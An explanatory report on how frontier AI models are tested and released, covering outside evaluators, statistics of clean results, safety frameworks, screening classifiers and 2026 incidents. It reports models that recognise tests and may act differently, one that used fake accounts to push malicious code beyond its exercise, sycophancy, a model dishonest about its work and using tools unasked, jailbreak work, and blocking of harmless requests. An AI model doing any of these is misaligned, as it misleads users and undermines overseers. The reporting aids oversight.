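Anthropic runs most of its tests in-house, according to its 2026 system cards. A developer's own staff can access any version of the model and start testing early, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. Developers therefore also hire specialist firms and give some access to government institutes and independent research groups.

The government testers include UK AISI, which had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both examined GPT-5 before its 2025 release, according to the Future of Life Institute. They tested what the model could do in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and how well its safeguards worked. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested whether GPT-5 could automate AI research, copy itself outside anyone's control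 or commit sabotage. Apollo Research, a safety lab, looked for covert and deceptive actions. METR and Apollo mostly study misbehaviour by the model itself, but their work also matters for misuse because other test results are harder to trust if a model deceives its testers.

The Future of Life Institute also collected the terms on which outsiders tested several models from 2025:

| Developer and model | Longest continuous access | Least restricted version shared | Right to publish |
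|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Over two weeks, up to three | No safety training or filters | Pre-release findings need approval; tests of the released model don't |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Over three weeks, up to five | Preview version with filters off | Google staff wrote the reports and did not name the testers |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Over five weeks | No safety training or filters | After company review and possible redaction |
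| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Early snapshot | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | No safety training or filters | No approval needed after release |

The access terms are the most generous that each company gave any tester, so other testers may have had less access. Much of the information came from the companies' own answers to a survey. A few weeks is enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to develop new attacks or organise a large trial with people. The version tested matters as much as the time allowed, because testers who have only the ordinary product can't easily tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or is refusing requests that would reveal it.

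Publication rights affect what the public can learn from outside evaluations. OpenAI had the final say over which outside findings went into its system card, although METR published its full report on GPT-5. METR staff worked under similar terms when they reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, which is a document rather than a model. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers expect different terms in future, now that Anthropic has given some outside evaluators much closer access to the company.

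A developer can also skip a particular tester. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to UK AISI, as Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Anthropic had not done this before. The institute tested the next model, Mythos 5.2, before its release.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose that testers send 300 harmful requests and the safeguards stop every one. The safeguards could still fail some of the time. If they fail on each request with probability p, and the requests are independent, the probability of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

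(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so after n attempts without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 attempts the limit is 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. Lowering it to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 attempts without a failure. A safeguard that fails once in 500 requests would pass a test of 300 attempts without a failure more than half the time.

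Estimating a failure rate from repeated attempts assumes that the attempts are independent, and in practice they often aren't. Three hundred rewordings of the same ten tricks may provide little more evidence than ten attempts, and ten attempts with no failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

The bound also assumes that future requests resemble those in the test, and attackers have good reason to send different ones. If 300 random codes fail to open a combination lock, another random guess is very unlikely to work, but a thief who can feel the dial click might still open it. People who attack a chatbot also get feedback, because they can see which wording it refuses, change it and try again. Once someone posts a working prompt online, the failure rate for everyone who copies it could be close to 100%, however low it was in the test.

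Persistence also helps an attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Knowing how much effort an attack took is therefore more useful than knowing what percentage of attempts failed. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. How reassuring that is depends on who looked, for how long, and whether they could adjust their attacks as they went.

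Capability tests have a similar problem, because a model that fails every attempt at a task may still be able to complete it. A model that can complete The Last Ones one time in ten would still fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, and an attacker may need only one success.

### An update that passed its tests

More test attempts don't reveal a problem that nobody measures. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

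OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing did not stop the update's release. The company's standard tests cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and safety, and the safety tests that can block a launch mostly concern direct harm by malicious users. The update's results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. But none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

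Some expert testers had sensed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against its favourable test results and launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial with users was a poor check for sycophancy because people often like being agreed with. That preference had probably also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

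By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an early trial for volunteers. It also promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement.

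Tests for misuse can have the same kind of gap as the tests of GPT-4o, though that case involved no misuse. If criminals come up with a type of fraud that isn't in any test set, a model could help with it and still get excellent scores.

### When the model recognises the test

A test is also less informative if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

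A model may consider that it is being tested without acting any differently. Anthropic looked for cases where this did change behaviour by examining the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how, or how much, the behaviour changed. This is a serious omission because, if the model refuses more often when it recognises a test, the published refusal rates are too high and nobody outside the company can tell by how much. Researchers can investigate this by suppressing the internal signs of test recognition and rerunning the test, and Anthropic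 did experiments of this kind on Mythos 5.

Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model's reasoning often treated its targets as simulated, for unsound reasons. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

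Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models recognising the test. If the models recognise the test, they may behave worse with customers than they did in testing.

A model's recognition that it is being tested is most likely to distort tests of its own choices, such as whether it refuses a request. It could also distort a capability test if the model deliberately underperforms, though Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 during internal use found no instances of this. Tests of how well a separate classifier blocks harmful requests should be less affected, because the classifier only has to label the text it receives.

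## How do test results decide whether a model is released, and to whom?

Test scores affect a release only once someone decides which scores matter. Developers try to decide this in advance, in a safety framework, so that people who want to ship a model can't pick the standard after seeing the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds among the elements shared by twelve companies' frameworks.

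### From a threat to a decision

A framework starts from a threat, such as a person with little training who wants to spread a dangerous virus. The developer sets a threshold by describing how capable a model would have to be to make that threat much worse. Testers then choose measurable stand-ins for the threshold. If the results suggest that the model has reached it, the framework requires certain safeguards. A designated group reviews the evidence that the safeguards work, and someone with authority approves, limits or refuses the release.

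OpenAI went through these steps for biology before it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create a known severe threat. OpenAI assumes that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so it tests whether the model can work out why an experiment failed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four such tests. For three, OpenAI set the bar at roughly the score that only the top fifth of human experts reach. For the multiple-choice test, it based the bar on the experts' most common answers.

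| Test | OpenAI's bar | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The multiple-choice test has 60 questions. Astra's score corresponds to 38 correct answers, well below the threshold, but it refused or only partly answered another 16. OpenAI counted those 16 as correct, because a model that refuses may still be able to answer correctly, and this raised Astra's score above the threshold. With three of four results above the threshold, OpenAI treated the model as High. It called this a precaution and noted that laboratory studies with people might change the conclusion.

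OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical, covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without people. Astra scored below the bar on all four current tests for Critical. It came closest when predicting which altered versions of a virus shell would package properly, scoring 0.528 against a bar of 0.600. OpenAI acknowledged that the bars for the other three tests were hard to set, and relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI also retired an older test, partly because some interim versions of the model had inferred a fact about the answers from a label in the test's software.

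### The same risk under three frameworks

The current documents are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Their lower thresholds for biological weapons are similar, but the documents differ on what must happen after a model reaches that threshold and who decides.

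| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help to someone with a basic technical background in making and using a known weapon | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known severe threat | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds harm on a severe scale |
| What must follow | Protections against weapons misuse, and a public report on the risk that remains | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release | Mitigations, and a written case that they are adequate |
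| Who decides | Company leadership, including a Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body within Google |
| Who can challenge the decision | A trust can request outside review of the risk report | The board can reverse it | Outside parties may advise where Google thinks it appropriate |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several of the company's departments, recommends safeguards. The chief executive can reject its advice, and only the board can then overrule that decision. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects members of the company's board. Anthropic says a change in April 2026 allowed the trust to request an external review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers. Those powers help the trust challenge the evidence, but they don't include a veto over a release.

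The table leaves out the "tracked" capability levels that Google DeepMind added alongside the critical ones in certain domains in April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2025, as updated). The company also applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level.

None of the three frameworks lets an outside tester or a government stop a release. A company can choose to listen to an outsider's advice, but its own employees or board members approve the release.

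### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

Astra's rating was higher in cybersecurity than in biology. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, since such a model could do harm before any customer has it.

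On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI was already slowing down because some of its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Astra was not involved in the break-in. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes a two-week pause in some training and a hold on the largest planned run. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August.

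By 1 September, OpenAI had settled on a rating of Critical for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and the system card describe part of the evidence. Experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and were not allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also took full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

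The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and its card describes success against two in the expert trials. The company could have argued for a lower rating on this evidence, so it seems to have applied its threshold cautiously.

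Yet it released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. The release depended on a second judgement, that the safeguards were now good enough. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat the model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59%. Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky, and classifiers and monitoring provide further protection. The model still failed to refuse about one request in twelve in the jailbreak tests, and OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how many would be too many. The framework's highest rating delayed Astra and restricted its most advanced hacking abilities, but most customers still got the model.

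### Releases that companies limited or cancelled

In April 2026, Anthropic made a stricter choice and gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that secure critical software, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that this gave defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached criminals. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Anthropic had also not finished the safeguards that a general release would need. The head start lasted only until June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the public.

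Google held back Gemini 4 Argon for an even shorter time. It announced the model on 30 September 2026 but limited it to a small group of testers working on cyber defence. Google planned to widen access once it was convinced that the model was sufficiently robust (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*), starting with paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). Thirteen days after the first announcement, it said the model was available to everyone (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Two weeks is enough time to test safeguards with real users and repair some of them, but few organisations could find and patch most of the weaknesses in their own systems in that time.

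On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra outright, a month before it was due out, for a reason that had little to do with misuse. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, quoted the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on two ways in which the model was worse than its predecessor. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* that OpenAI had confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

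The standard in this case was the previous model's behaviour, not a level of dangerous ability. A model can fall below every capability threshold and still be too unreliable to release, and OpenAI had acknowledged in August that it needed to go beyond its current framework. The cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026), and is the clearest of these cases of test results stopping a release.

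Senator Chris Van Hollen, who had asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra, welcomed the cancellation. But he wrote that without mandatory standards, "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing", in a post that lamplighter (2026) shared in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*.

### Who gets the less restricted model

Restricted access means releasing a model, or its riskier abilities, only to users the developer has vetted. In the earlier hospital example, checking the administrator's identity and employer might distinguish her from the criminal, even though the text of her request could not.

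In a 2024 plan, Anthropic said that before loosening safeguards for a partner, it would check how trustworthy the partner was and how beneficial its intended use was. This vetting would compensate for the relaxed safeguards. Current access programmes mostly serve defenders against hacking. Google's programme gives early access to organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Some of these partners also get Gemini models built for cybersecurity, which they can use in CodeMender, a tool that finds and patches flaws.

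Vetted users often get the same underlying model with fewer refusals. In August 2026 OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates. For Astra, OpenAI opened advanced security work to a small group of testers, with access through a programme called Daybreak Blue to follow. The hacking scores OpenAI published in *Path to Astra* came from the Daybreak Blue configuration, so ordinary customers should not expect the same results.

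Vetting also has weaknesses. It establishes who holds an account, but an employee can misuse the account or a thief can steal it, and the damage could be greater because the model refuses fewer requests. Small organisations may also have to wait for access. Project Glasswing began with a small group, and Anthropic has since added Claude Mythos 5 to its Claude Security product and planned to expand its verification programme. The protection ends once a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model or releases one with weaker controls.

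### Vague thresholds

Much of the criticism of frameworks concerns their wording. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI's High threshold for biology doesn't make clear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. These are very different dangers, and a developer could defend either reading after seeing its results. The piece also found it "very unclear" how much assurance would be enough for safeguards against misuse, a complaint that applies to the Astra release.

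The companies admit part of this. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research now required assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. In May, weeks before it released Claude Mythos 5, it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it aimed to track the real threat better, and that may well be right. But because Anthropic writes the threshold, runs the tests and sells the model, it will find it hard to convince outsiders that the upcoming release did not influence the revision.

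More precise wording would not necessarily fix the problem. Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold safety margin, called a "scaling buffer", so that tests would give warning before a model became dangerous. A year later, the company acknowledged that some of its tests had not been designed to establish the margin and that it couldn't predict the margin with confidence using its methods. It had also finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Exact rules at least made these failures visible by giving people a standard to check the company against.

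### Weaker promises to pause

The more serious charge is that companies have retreated from promises to pause development. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The February 2026 rewrite removed that commitment as a binding rule and replaced it with regular risk reports, a roadmap of safety goals and separate recommendations for the whole industry. Five weeks later, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, even where the policy did not require one. Any company can do this, but outsiders can't hold a company to a pause unless it has promised one.

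Smaller changes have gone in the same direction. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders (skilled employees who might steal a model). In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, handling it through other policies instead. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also introduced a clause allowing the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

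Both companies justify these changes by pointing to competitors, and Anthropic's current policy has an appendix on commitments related to them. Anthropic (2026) argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument is strongest when rivals are close behind, because a pause then delays the danger very little. A developer with a year's lead could stop for months and still be ahead.

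If each developer may relax its rules when a rival does, one careless release can lead all of them to loosen their rules. This is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge of 2024 to hold back a model that no safeguard could make safe enough, since that pledge made no exception for competition. OpenAI's experience in 2026 offers some evidence that a developer can pause briefly and remain competitive. It held up training for weeks and scrapped a finished model while competing with Anthropic and Google. No leading developer has yet tested whether it could stop for a year and remain competitive.

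## What screens requests during use, and what happens when someone gets past it?

The developers of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra released them to the public partly because they had added classifiers that run while people use the models and screen for misuse. A developer can't retrain a large model every time somebody finds a new jailbreak, but it can replace the classifiers within weeks.

### Building a classifier from a list of rules

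Anthropic's current classifiers build on a design from January 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a written list of what to block and what to allow, which they called a constitution. This list is much narrower than the constitution that describes Claude's values. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics include purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the allowed topics include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals.

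A model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for every category on the list. The developer translates, paraphrases and disguises these examples so that the training data includes the same content in many forms. The developer also adds ordinary harmless text, then trains a language model to distinguish allowed content from prohibited content. The allowed categories are important because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry is likely to treat all chemistry as dangerous. If a new threat appears, the developer edits the list, generates new examples and trains the classifier again.

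The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the request before the model answered. The other checked the answer as the model wrote it, because chat apps show text as it appears and customers dislike waiting. After each token, this second classifier estimated how likely the whole answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once the estimate passed a set threshold.

Screening like this can also fail because of ordinary software errors. During testing, one such error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a response. This made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests.

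### How well the first versions worked

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, whose results are easily confused. About 183 active participants, offered prizes of up to $15,000, spent more than 3,000 hours, by the researchers' estimate, trying to get past the first version and obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But this prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's app, too much for a commercial product.

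The second version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless categories and a set of rules about chemical weapons only. It cut the success rate of a large set of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%. It also raised refusals of real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. Those increases are bearable, but this version had not faced thousands of hours of human attacks. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader rules from the first test, the false-positive rate on the app's traffic was about 1.74%.

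They also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different set-ups. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against the ordinary trained model. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Even without safety training the rate was low, probably because participants had rewritten the questions so heavily to get past the screening. The classifiers accounted for most of the reduction. Safety training did little against these prompts, though it would do better against the clumsy requests that make up much ordinary misuse.

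### Cheaper screening

The 2025 output classifier checked answers without the questions, and some harmful answers look harmless on their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer and the question together. This was harder to get past but used about 50% more compute, because a larger model had to check every answer.

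To cut the cost, the researchers put a cheap check in front of the expensive one. The cheap check can afford to be wrong often, because its flag only sends a conversation for a second look. In the final version this first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model computes anyway as it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total suggests harm. Training averages the total over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set it off. If the total is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two:

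final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65. The system blocks the answer only if this score exceeds its threshold. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal.

People attacked each design to try to get answers to eight questions about weapons. In this table, a serious jailbreak is one that got more than five questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

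| Design | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system of Cunningham and colleagues clearly uses much less compute. Its false-positive rate is 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for the last-generation system in the same tests. That is a smaller improvement than their comparison with the 2025 paper's 0.38% suggests.

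The evidence on robustness is also weaker. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average. If the attempts were independent, the testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. The participants found no universal jailbreak in either two-stage design, but experts working outside the bounty programme found some in the version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence than the hours suggest, at least where the most skilled attackers are working elsewhere.

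### What one flag is worth

A classifier can catch nearly every harmful request and still be wrong about nearly everything it flags. Suppose that people send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful in some serious way. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It therefore catches 99 harmful requests, misses one, and flags about 50,000 harmless ones:

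P(harmful, given a flag) = 99 / (99 + 50,000) ≈ 0.2%

Only about one flag in 500 is correct, because harmful requests are so rare. The classifier is still useful, since a flagged request is roughly 200 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests were harmful, as might be true of petty fraud, about one in six of its flags would be correct.

A single flag justifies less action against a user when the harm is rarer. The developer can run a second check or withhold one answer, which does little harm to an innocent person. If it closed the account behind every flag in the first example, it would ban about 500 innocent customers for each guilty one, assuming that each flag came from a different person. Reporting them all to the police would harm the innocent customers even more.

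A second classifier helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would also flag 98 of the 99 harmful requests but only about 250 of the 50,000 harmless ones. More than a quarter of the remaining flags would be correct, and a small team could read all 350 or so. In practice, two classifiers trained on similar data tend to make mistakes on the same requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, which is one reason the pairing worked well.

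Even their refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals in 10 million requests. If these included 99 of the 100 harmful ones, about 98% of the refused requests would still be harmless. So how a system responds to a flagged request matters as well as how accurately it flags them. It can refuse outright, cut off an answer halfway, warn the user or steer the model towards a safer reply. It can also hand the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic chose to do for Fable 5.

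### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, about two months after restricting Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Classifiers screened requests to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions.

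The fallback made broad screening tolerable because a student whose harmless biology question was flagged still got an answer from a slightly weaker model instead of a refusal. The arrangement also relies on the weaker model being unable to do serious damage. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The same has to be true of any newer fallback, including Opus 5, which was in use by August.

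Anthropic had also set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 1, and only requests above 0.5 are worth blocking, but the developer blocks everything above 0.2. The classifier then refuses requests between 0.2 and 0.5, most of which are harmless. It also stops an attacker who disguises a request that should score 0.9 so that it scores 0.4. Someone who gets a request that should score 0.3 past the classifier has technically beaten the safeguard, but the answer they get is probably harmless.

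Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited:** ransomware, other malware and sabotage of physical systems such as power or water.
- **High-risk dual use:** penetration testing, writing exploits, and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss.
- **Low-risk dual use:** scanning public systems, and finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find.
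- **Benign:** debugging, patching and analysing logs.

The classifiers aim to block the first two groups and allow the fourth. They also block much of the third, which provides most of the safety margin. In the earlier hospital example, the request to log in to every server with a known flaw falls in the high-risk group, so Fable 5 should block it for both the administrator and the criminal. Anthropic expects to keep blocking such work until it has better ways to limit it to known good actors.

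The safeguards did well in most tests before launch. Outsiders in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. An external partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. UK AISI got further, and the head of its red team, Xander Davies, reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Within a few hours his team had a method that worked on single questions, and after two more days it sometimes worked on tasks with several steps. Anthropic disclosed this progress at launch and released the model anyway. It argued that nobody can completely prevent universal jailbreaks, and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at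 scale.

### Three days on the market

Fable 5 was taken offline because Amazon researchers got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by SiliconANGLE, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the finding.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the model or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for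 everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

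The government had some reason to act before it was sure the warning was right. The warning came from a company it regarded as a credible partner, and a British team had just publicly described its own progress against the same safeguards. If the safeguards failed, the model could hack better than all but the most skilled humans, and Anthropic had refused to withdraw it. Waiting for confirmation risked data theft and system damage that couldn't be undone.

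The order was poorly suited to preventing misuse through jailbreaks, though, because a jailbreak works the same way for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to enforce a ban based on nationality, the American would have kept access. The ban also affected people the government had no complaint against. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost the model overnight in the middle of research. A European Commission spokesman asked that such measures not discriminate against partners.

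### Weaker models and a new classifier

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the Amazon report with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. On this account, the Amazon researchers had got past the safety margin and reached routine defensive work, but nothing that only Fable 5 could do.

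The comparison of outputs is strong evidence about what Amazon obtained but weaker evidence about the method, because an attacker with the same method and more time might have got further. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, while its best products were off the market. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the severity as still contested two weeks after the order.

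Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It reports that the classifier blocks the specific method in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers lack the detail an attacker would need. The classifier also produces more false positives during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right that the method was fairly harmless, blocking it made work harder for many programmers with little reason, a decision that is easier to understand if the aim was to get the order lifted. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

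On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which numbered over 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

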